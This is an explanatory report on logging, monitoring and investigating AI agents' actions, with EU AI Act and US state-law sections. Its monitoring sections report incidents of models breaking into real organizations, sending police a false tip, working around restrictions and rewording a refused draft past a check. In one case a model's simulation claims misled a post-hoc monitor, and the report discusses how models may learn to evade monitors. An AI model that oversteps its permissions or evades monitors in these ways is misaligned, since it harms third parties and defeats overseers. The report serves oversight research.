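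The method works only if the operator marks the text when the agents produce it. That requires control over how the model picks tokens, which a company that rents a commercial model may not have. Heavy rewriting degrades the marks, and the researchers did not consider attackers who forge or remove them. For the office email, the marks might suggest which agent wrote the sentence that disclosed too much, but they could not show whether a colleague approved the email or the mail server accepted it.

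## Reviewing the log

Protecting a log from alteration is of little use if nobody reads it. On July 18, 2026, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police website stored the tip, and Anthropic stored a transcript of the run. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later.

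Reading an alert doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In the OpenAI incident, staff investigated an alert in June and advised that the run did not need to stop.

### Rules, people and models as reviewers

A program that applies fixed rules can check every entry with very little computation and always gives the same answer. For example, the office could search its log for any email that went out without an approval identifier. But the program finds only the problems that somebody thought to write a rule for. Anthropic had forbidden the model that sent the police tip to open or use accounts, give out personal details, buy anything or make destructive submissions. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A mediator enforcing the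 same list would probably have let the tip through too.

People can judge things that no rule covers, such as whether an email reveals more than it should. They are slow, though, so they usually read a sample, and random samples are bad at finding rare events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, using automated tools after the runs had ended. When it later searched 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. The chance that a random 1% sample would have included even one of the six is

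1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

Sampling is more useful for checking other reviewers. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen runs that the software passed and finds nothing harmful, the calculation used earlier for test actions gives 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the runs it passed are harmful. People can also be too quick to reject a warning. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some valid alerts about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

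A second language model can read far more than people can and can recognize problems that nobody wrote a rule for. It costs more to run than a rule, its mistakes are harder to predict, and the agent's own text can mislead it.

Each kind of reviewer can work before an action takes effect or afterwards:

| Reviewer | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Can check every call in milliseconds | Can search old logs again whenever somebody writes a new rule |
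| People | Practical only for a few important calls | Suited to random samples and to runs that software has flagged |
| Another model | Adds cost and delay to each call it reads | Can read whole runs in bulk |

A reviewer that acts before the email goes out can prevent the disclosure, but it sees only the run so far, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A reviewer that reads the log after the run can see how it ended and compare it with other logs, and a false alarm wastes only the time of whoever checks it. Most operators need both, because some harmful calls look harmless until later events reveal the harm.

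Reviewing tool calls before they run causes another problem during training. A model rewarded only when it avoids the monitor may learn to evade it. Anthropic modified its blocking software for training environments to avoid encouraging this.

### A two-stage reviewer

Having a model review every action is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues, in a study from October 2026, put a cheap filter in front of the model. Their system works in four steps:

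1. It records the agent's actions, its written reasoning and its exchanges with outside resources in a store that the agent cannot change.
2. Before each action runs, the filter compares it with a set of rules. Some rules look at the action alone, such as a risky shell command. Others look for a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's prompt before the agent tries to send something out.
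3. If a rule matches, a language model reads the action together with the task, the agent's recent records and the reason for the match. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
4. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run. The system then blocks the pending action, shuts the agent down and saves the explanation as an incident report.

The researchers did not write the rules by hand. They started with a single rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. Another language model then studied the system's mistakes on 80 practice runs and proposed new rules and new instructions for the reviewer. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised the score

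*J* = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀

Here TPR is the share of harmful runs the system flags, FPR is the share of harmless runs it flags, and *C*/*C*₀ is its token use relative to the starting version. They repeated this five times and then froze the result.

For the test, the group replayed 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of workplace tasks in which agents use files, a shell, a browser and a chat program. Of the runs, 81 were harmful and 68 harmless. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the reviewer.

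| Method | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Actions reviewed per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Filter before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Filter after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66. Before tuning, the reviewer read most of the actions and still caught few harmful runs. Better instructions for the reviewer therefore probably contributed a lot to the improvement, along with better choices of what it should read.

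#### What the reviewer missed

Ten harmful runs were caught only when the model reviewed every action. In five of them, the filter had skipped the action that mattered:

- an upgrade to a software component
- a call from Python code that was not on the filter's list of keywords
- a final report that no rule covered
- two browser clicks, which the log identified only by element number

The two clicks were a recording failure, not a review failure. In the other five runs, the reviewer read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently or gave too few suspicious labels to flag the run, so a broader filter would not have helped.

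These ten cases are among the 22 harmful runs that the tuned system missed. The other 12 got past both the filtered review and the full one, and Zhang and colleagues do not analyze them.

#### How far to trust the figures

Some of the detections were accidental. Anthropic's safety system sometimes blocked Claude from reading a record because of its harmful content, and the researchers counted each of these refusals as a flag. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 depended entirely on a refusal. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. One refusal came from a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and it no longer occurred when the researchers removed that word. Counting refusals as flags is a cautious policy, but a company that switched to a reviewer with fewer refusals might see its detection rate fall.

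The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because 5.9% is only 4 runs out of 68, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set of 33 harmless runs, the tuned system flagged 24.2%, twice as many as before tuning.

The test was probably easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers kept only runs that two separate checks had both labeled clearly harmful or clearly safe, which removed many ambiguous ones. The recorded agents were also old models, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, and newer models may do harm in less obvious ways.

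Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, one to obtain a secret key and the other to destroy a data store. In each simulation, the filtered system caught all ten attack runs, raised no false alarms, and used more than 80% fewer tokens than full review. But catching ten out of ten attacks is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The harmless runs also contained no legitimate sensitive operations, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

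### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

More than half of the test runs were harmful. Of the 63 runs that the tuned system flagged, 59 (94%) were harmful. In a company where nearly every run is harmless, almost all of the same system's alarms would be false.

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs and one in 10,000 is harmful. There are then 100 harmful runs and 999,900 harmless ones. With the rates from the test, the tuned system would catch

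100 × 0.728 ≈ 73

harmful runs and raise

999,900 × 0.059 ≈ 59,000

false alarms. More generally, if π is the share of runs that are harmful, *T* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

which here comes to about 0.12%, or one alarm in 810.

| | Review of every action | Tuned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught, out of 100 | about 82 | about 73 |
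| False alarms | about 118,000 | about 59,000 |
| Alarms for each harmful run caught | about 1,450 | about 810 |
| Tokens, at the test's average cost | 47.8 billion | 14.6 billion |

A person who spent five minutes on each of the tuned system's alarms would need about 4,900 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Because the system shuts down any agent it flags, it would also have stopped 59,000 legitimate jobs. Reviewing every action would catch about nine more harmful runs but would also raise another 59,000 false alarms.

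Harmful runs can be rarer than one in 10,000. Anthropic's six break-in runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, even though they came from exercises in which the model had instructions to attack something.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.9% to about 0.007% for half the alarms to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low would take around 41,000 harmless test runs without a false alarm, by the approximate bound of 3/*n*, and the study had only 68 harmless runs.

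A second check on the flagged runs would help. If it kept 90% of the harmful runs and only 1% of the harmless ones, a person would review some 660 alarms, about 66 of them real. This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A similar model reading the same text would probably misclassify many of the same runs, so the second check should use different evidence where possible, such as the mail server's log.

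A company can also sort alarms by what is at stake, so that a person reviews those about sent emails or deleted files before those about files the agent only read. It can use the blocking version of the reviewer for a few kinds of action, where wrongly stopping a job is an acceptable risk, and leave the rest for later review.

### Anthropic's late reviews in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day of starting. In each, Claude was told during an exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open, and Claude broke into a real organization's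 systems.

The earliest of the three incidents was in April. Anthropic had the transcripts all along and found the incidents quickly once somebody looked for the right thing. It told the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress objected that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months.

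In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation organization METR for an independent investigation, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its original search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the original search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Preparing for outside review exposed the gap, which is a good argument for having such reviews.

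Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The search had two stages, much like the Purdue system. The first selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and in the second Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, according to the report of September 9.

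This result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it depends on the first stage. A harmful run with none of the signs that stage looked for would never have reached Claude. The result also did not rule out less serious cases, and the company reported some a month later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, when Claude could not complete its task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

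The police tip, one of the cases, took 72 days to find and more than another week to report. The police say they learned of it on October 7, after 81 days in all, though Anthropic gives the date as October 8, after it had finished a technical review. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The consequences were small only because a spam filter caught it.

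Anthropic has responded by moving from reviewing actions afterwards towards blocking them. By the end of August, it had software that monitors its cybersecurity tests for attempts to leave the test environment. The software stops such an attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Bot Mutiny notes that the new tools blocked every case in the October report when Anthropic tested them. That test was necessary but easy to pass, because the builders already knew what the monitor had to catch.

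### When the agent's reasoning misleads the reviewer

In the most serious of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation. When Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor that reviews runs after they end, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions and would probably have missed the incident, because it treated the model's statements as evidence that nobody was being harmed. With the reasoning removed, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

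In another of the incidents, removing the reasoning would have been a mistake. An unreleased research model eventually realized that its target was real and wrote about the harm. The monitor flagged the run because of what the model had written, and did not flag the tool calls or results on their own.

A reviewer could therefore read each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and flag the run if either reading raises concern. This would have caught both cases. It would also add false alarms, which are already the main drawback of review, so it makes most sense for runs where the agent could do serious damage.

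Reviewing actions before they run gave mixed results too. Anthropic estimated that auto mode, its automated approver for Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run may have looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the approver's instructions permitted.

Human investigators can also trust an agent's account too much. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, largely because Claude kept describing a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

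Anthropic changed its mind after showing the tool results to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could recognize signs of a real system, so its belief that it was in a simulation was not just a reasonable reading of the evidence. It is harder to say whether that belief was in any sense insincere, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

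### Finding the step that caused a failure

Detecting that a run failed is easier than finding where it went wrong. *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best results at the time were 53.5% accuracy for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

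*TRAIL*, another benchmark from 2025, has 148 long traces in which people marked each error's type and location. The best model at its release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Both benchmarks' scores come from models now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models can do, but they show that naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step.

Some of the difficulty comes from the log rather than the reader. Shah and Kathrotia's records of state transfers made the right step much easier to find.

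An investigator can also test a suspected cause by resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point with one thing changed to see how often the outcome changes. Anthropic used this method after Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The investigators tested whether the model would have stopped if it had had better evidence that the company was real, or if it had known that it lacked permission.

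| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model still engaged the real company |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Statements about permission made a large difference, but proof that the company was real made almost none. The operator should therefore state the limits of a task explicitly. Reading the original log alone could not have supported this conclusion as well.

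Replay has limits. In some of Anthropic's replays, another model had to invent tool results, so the conditions did not exactly match the original ones. The replayed model also starts with a history of its predecessor's bad behavior and may simply continue it. Replay is possible only if the harness kept the exact text the model read and the operator can still run the same version of the model.

### Reconstructing the customer email

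We can use the office's complaint as an example of a full investigation. Suppose the customer's copy of the email includes the sentence "Because of past payment difficulties, we cannot extend your credit", and the company considers this judgment internal. The investigator has the log of run 118 shown earlier, with the stored drafts and tool results.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The investigator copies the log, the drafts, the agent's memories and the mail server's records, and suspends any automatic deletion. The copied log's hashes should match the last ones the company published.

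2. **Look for gaps.** The call identifiers in run 118 jump from 13 to 15 and from 15 to 17. Calls 14 and 16 may belong to other runs that share the numbering, or their entries may be missing. The investigator has to settle this before treating the log as complete.

3. **Start from the effect and work backwards.** The mail server's record of the email should match `call_17`, which the mediator released at 14:02:10. If no call matched, the email might have come from a script or a person using the same account. The investigator also checks that the customer's copy is identical to draft B.

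4. **Trace the disputed sentence to its source.** It could have come from the customer record, the outside service's reply, an old memory or a summary of earlier text. Suppose the customer record contains the internal note "Slow payer, do not extend credit" and nothing else the agent read mentions credit. The note is then the likely source, and a prompt injection from the outside service is unlikely.

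5. **Compare the refused draft with the sent one.** The mediator refused draft A because it contained internal notes. If draft A quoted the note and draft B expressed the same judgment in other words, the agent's rewording got past the check without removing the information. The log cannot show whether the agent was trying to evade the check or had misunderstood the refusal.

6. **Check the rules and the approval that applied at the time.** The email went to the right address during permitted hours, after one retry and with one valid approval from a colleague who had not set the task. On this record the agent broke none of the office's ten rules. Employee 61 approved the email 88 seconds after the mediator held it, having seen the recipient and the full text of draft B. But the entry does not list draft A or the reason for its refusal among the things employee 61 saw.

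7. **Test the explanation.** With the real tools disconnected, the investigator can replay the run from the refusal many times. One set of replays keeps the original message, and another states that the agent must remove the information and not just reword it. If the sentence disappears in the second set, the wording of the refusal was probably part of the cause.

8. **Search for similar cases.** The investigator looks through older logs for emails that the mediator refused over internal notes and released after a retry. A person should read a random sample of the emails that this search does not select, because the search may have missed cases, as Anthropic's did in July.

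The written finding should separate what the records establish, what they make likely and what they do not show. The records establish that the company sent the sentence and that a colleague approved it. They make it likely that the agent reworded an internal note. They do not show why the agent did so, or whether employee 61 should have recognized the sentence as confidential without knowing about the earlier refusal. The company can immediately start informing approvers of earlier refusals by showing them any refused drafts alongside the new one.

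## Meeting legal duties and technical standards on logging

The office investigator could trace the disputed sentence because the office had stored refused drafts, approvals and tool results. Few laws clearly require a company to keep such detailed records. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

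### Recording and retention in the EU AI Act

The Act gives different duties to a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. In the office example, the provider might be the software company that sells the agent, and the deployer would be the office.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. A system must be able to record events that help people notice risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. How much it has to record depends on its intended purpose.

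activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. These duties cover only logs under the party's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the minimum. If the office agent searched the web through a server tool, the detailed log of the search might be on the model company's machines, outside the office's control.

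Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an organizational chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Employee 61's approval would be part of this evidence.

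Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* puts the maximum fine for failing to meet the logging duties at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Writing software is not one of these areas, so a coding agent like the one that deleted Lemkin's database would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

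Answering customers' emails is not on the list either, but evaluating a person's creditworthiness is. The office agent would probably be high-risk if it decided from payment records whether to extend credit to private customers, but probably not if it assessed only companies or passed on a decision a colleague had already made.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close several ways around the rules:

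- Having a colleague approve each decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class.
- If one agent checks payment histories and another writes the refusals, they count as a single system.
- An agent sold for any office task can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses.
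- If the office took an email agent that was not high-risk and gave it credit decisions to make, the office could take on the provider's duties, including the duty to build in logging.

The European Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until July 23, 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. An office agent on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. It would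 lose the exemption if replacing its model with a newer one counts as a significant design change, which courts may have to decide.

### Logging without a mediator

Article 12 requires logging but not mediation. A system can comply by recording events after they happen, without any component that can refuse a call. The Act's closest requirement is in Article 14, on human oversight, under which the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it. This is much weaker than checking each call, because overseers who are not watching when the agent sends the email cannot stop it.

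The article does not mention tool calls, protection against tampering or comparison with other logs. Help Net Security sensibly suggests that companies ask whether their logs cover every decision point and survive tampering, but the article does not explicitly require either.

Suppose the office agent is high-risk and its provider wants to record as little as possible. The log of the customer email might be:

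```
13:58:05   run started     office-agent, version 12
13:58:05   read_record     completed
13:59:20   query_service   completed
14:02:11   send_email      completed
14:02:11   run ended       no errors
```

The log is automatic, and a deployer could use it to monitor whether the agent was working. But it omits the recipient, the text, the employee who set the task, the refused draft and the approval. If a script had sent a second email, the log would omit that too. The investigator could learn little more than that the agent sent something at 14:02.

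A regulator could object that a refusal over internal notes is clearly an event "relevant for" identifying risks, so the system had to be able to record it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) goes further, arguing that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight.

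The provider could cite the article's third paragraph, which lists minimum log fields for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must name the people who verified each result. Because the legislators required a reviewer's name for only this kind of system, the provider could argue that other systems' logs don't need one. The regulator's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the wording is loose enough for a provider to try this argument.

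Another gap in the wording is that neither article plainly requires the deployer to leave logging switched on. The provider must make logging possible, and the deployer must keep the logs that the system generates. A deployer that turned logging off might still be in breach, because it would struggle to show that it was monitoring the system. An explicit duty to keep logging on would be easier to enforce.

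### Incident reports and audits in US states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, not the companies that use agents.

| Law | Takes effect | Duty that depends on records |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
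| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits.

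None of these laws prescribes a log of tool calls, but a developer would find it hard to comply without one. It cannot describe an incident within 72 hours if it first has to work out which of its agents was involved. Anthropic took nine or ten days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip after finding it. That would have met a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one. (The tip probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident, since California's definition is concerned with deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.)

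California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so the 72 days that the tip sat unread in Anthropic's logs would not have counted. Such a deadline encourages quick reporting but does little to make developers read their logs, and a developer that reads its logs less often will discover fewer incidents to report. Annual audits could correct this if auditors check how the developer searches its logs as well as what it has reported.

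### Technical standards and their status

A law can leave out the details if a technical standard supplies them. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has requested and officially listed) is presumed to comply with the requirement that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, including any on logging, were still in development.

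The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging that reached the draft stage in 2025. It is meant to define common logging capabilities and a shared model of the information in a log. Even once finished, the standard would not give a company the presumption of compliance until the EU listed it.

In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, published a concept paper called *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organizations can identify agents and control their access. It invites comments on questions including how to log agents' actions so that the log resists tampering and links each action to a person's authorization. The paper imposes no requirements.

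The internet draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is more specific about logs. It has four types of record:

- interactions, such as a user's request or approval
- actions, recorded where they take effect
- delegations of authority
- changes in permission

The user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep a record, and a shared identifier links the records. For the customer email, the mail service would record the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. An independent store holds the records, because a third party cannot verify an agent's actions from the agent's own records alone.

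Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. Their draft was a proposal by two individuals, intended only as information, and it expired on November 19, 2026, so a company could use the design but could not claim to follow a standard.

The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach their tools, is much more widely adopted. It defines how an agent's software requests a tool and receives the result, so it gives a mediator a regular format to read. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, 2026) credits the July 2026 release with letting companies centrally control which agents may connect to which systems. But the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing and logging, so a company could follow it correctly and keep no record of its agents' calls.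 The new access controls would show that the office agent had permission to use the mail server, but not what it sent.

### Keeping personal data and secrets out of the log

A log detailed enough for the office investigation also puts the people recorded in it at risk. It contains a customer's payment history, an internal judgment about their credit, and the names of employees. It could reveal that employee 61 took 88 seconds to approve an email, which a manager might use to judge that person's work. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it.

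It is safest to keep sensitive data out of the log entirely. If the mediator records a request before adding the mail server's password, the password cannot leak from that record. The agent may still come across secrets in the files it reads, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did. The harness can scan tool results for passwords and keys before storing the results, but the scan will miss some and will occasionally remove text that an investigator needs.

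Where a reviewer needs to match a value but not read it, a keyed hash can stand in for it:

*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

Here *m* is the value, such as a customer number, *k* is a secret key and *t* is the stored token. HMAC is a standard way of computing a hash that depends on a key. The same customer always gets the same token, so a reviewer can collect all the entries about one customer without learning who it is. However, a reader can also see that somebody complained 40 times and may guess the name. Changing the key every month limits this linking, but it makes an attack that lasts several months harder to follow. Anyone who has the key can also test guesses about the value behind a token, so the office should keep the key away from the people who read the log.

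Sharing identifiers between companies also leaks information. If the office passed its full chain of delegation to the outside service, the service would learn which employee was handling the complaint and roughly how the office organizes its agents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at the company's boundary and keeping the record of what it stands for inside the company. They also point out that publishing a hash in a public log reveals that an interaction took place and when, even though nobody can read its contents.

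### Who may read the log

The remaining text should be in a separate encrypted store. Most reviewers need only the times, tool names, decisions and tokens. An investigator who needs the text of an email can request that text alone and give a reason, and the store should record the request. The office could require two people to approve decryption of the most sensitive material.

Restricting access too tightly would defeat the purpose of inspection. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent did on their authority. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow this while also tracing actions to a person and keeping them within that person's instructions. The customer who complained also has a claim to see the entries about the email, and EU law gives people a general right to see the personal data a company holds on them. A log that separates each customer's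 text makes such requests easier to answer without revealing anyone else's data.

Employees also need to know that the log exists. An employer in the EU must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

### Deleting text without breaking the chain

An ordinary hash chain makes deletion awkward. If the chain covers the text of the email and the office deletes that text, a checking program can no longer recompute the hash and cannot distinguish lawful deletion from tampering. The solution is to chain a commitment to the text instead of the text itself:

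*c* = *H*(*n* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the email, *n* is a long random number generated for that record, and *H* is the hash function. The permanent record contains *c*, while the separate store holds *m* and *n*. To delete the email, the office erases both *m* and *n*. The chain can still be verified, because it depends only on *c*.

Including an unknown 256-bit random number in the hash makes it infeasible to find a customer number by guessing. Without the random number, a computer that tries ten million hashes a second would find an eight-digit customer number within ten seconds.

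After the deletion, the log entry might be:

```
14:02:10   call_17   send_email   released under ap_52
           recipient:   token 9c41
           body:        commitment 7e02
later entry:            body of call_17 erased, retention rule 3
```

The deletion has its own entry, so an auditor can see that it followed a rule. The auditor can still confirm that the agent sent an email under an approval, but not what the email disclosed. If the office erased the text but kept *n*, it could check whether a copy supplied by the customer was genuine. But anyone who stole *n* could test guesses about the text, so keeping it is sensible only for emails likely to lead to disputes.

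Erasure is incomplete if backups still contain the text. Encrypting each text with its own key helps, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, provided the backups do not include the key.

### How long to keep records

The main reason to keep logs longer than six months is that companies discover problems late. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in January 2026 and came to light in August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months might never have found it. Legal disputes can start even later, because the 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office five years from an infringement to use its enforcement powers over the systems it supervises. By then, a company that kept logs only for the six-month minimum could have deleted evidence that would have counted against it or cleared it. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but that doesn't recover logs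 the company has already deleted.

The case for shorter retention is that every stored record can leak. At 3,000 records a day, a thief who copied the office's log would get about 549,000 records if the office kept them for six months, and about 5.5 million if it kept them for five years. Most would concern customers who never complained. Old records also become less useful as the office replaces its models and rules, but the payment histories in them can embarrass customers for a long time.

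Data protection law does not simply favor deletion. Under the EU's general data protection rules, the right to have data erased has exceptions for records that a law requires a company to keep and for data it needs for legal claims. These exceptions do not justify keeping everything in case a dispute arises, so the office would need a reason for each kind of record. A schedule might be:

| Part of the log | Period | Reason |
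|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent only read | One year | Leaves some time for late discoveries beyond the Act's six-month minimum |
| Sent emails and refused drafts | Two years | Customers may dispute them later |
| Times, decisions, approvals and commitments | Five years | Shows whether the agent had authority, with little personal content |
| History behind a stored memory | As long as the memory | The memory can still affect the agent |
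| Anything under investigation | Until the matter ends | Deletion would destroy evidence |

These periods are examples, and an office with different risks would choose others. Splitting the log this way lets the office keep evidence that actions were authorized for years without keeping every customer's correspondence for as long. But if a complaint about the disclosed sentence arrived in the third year, the office could still prove that employee 61 had approved an email, but it could no longer check what the email said.
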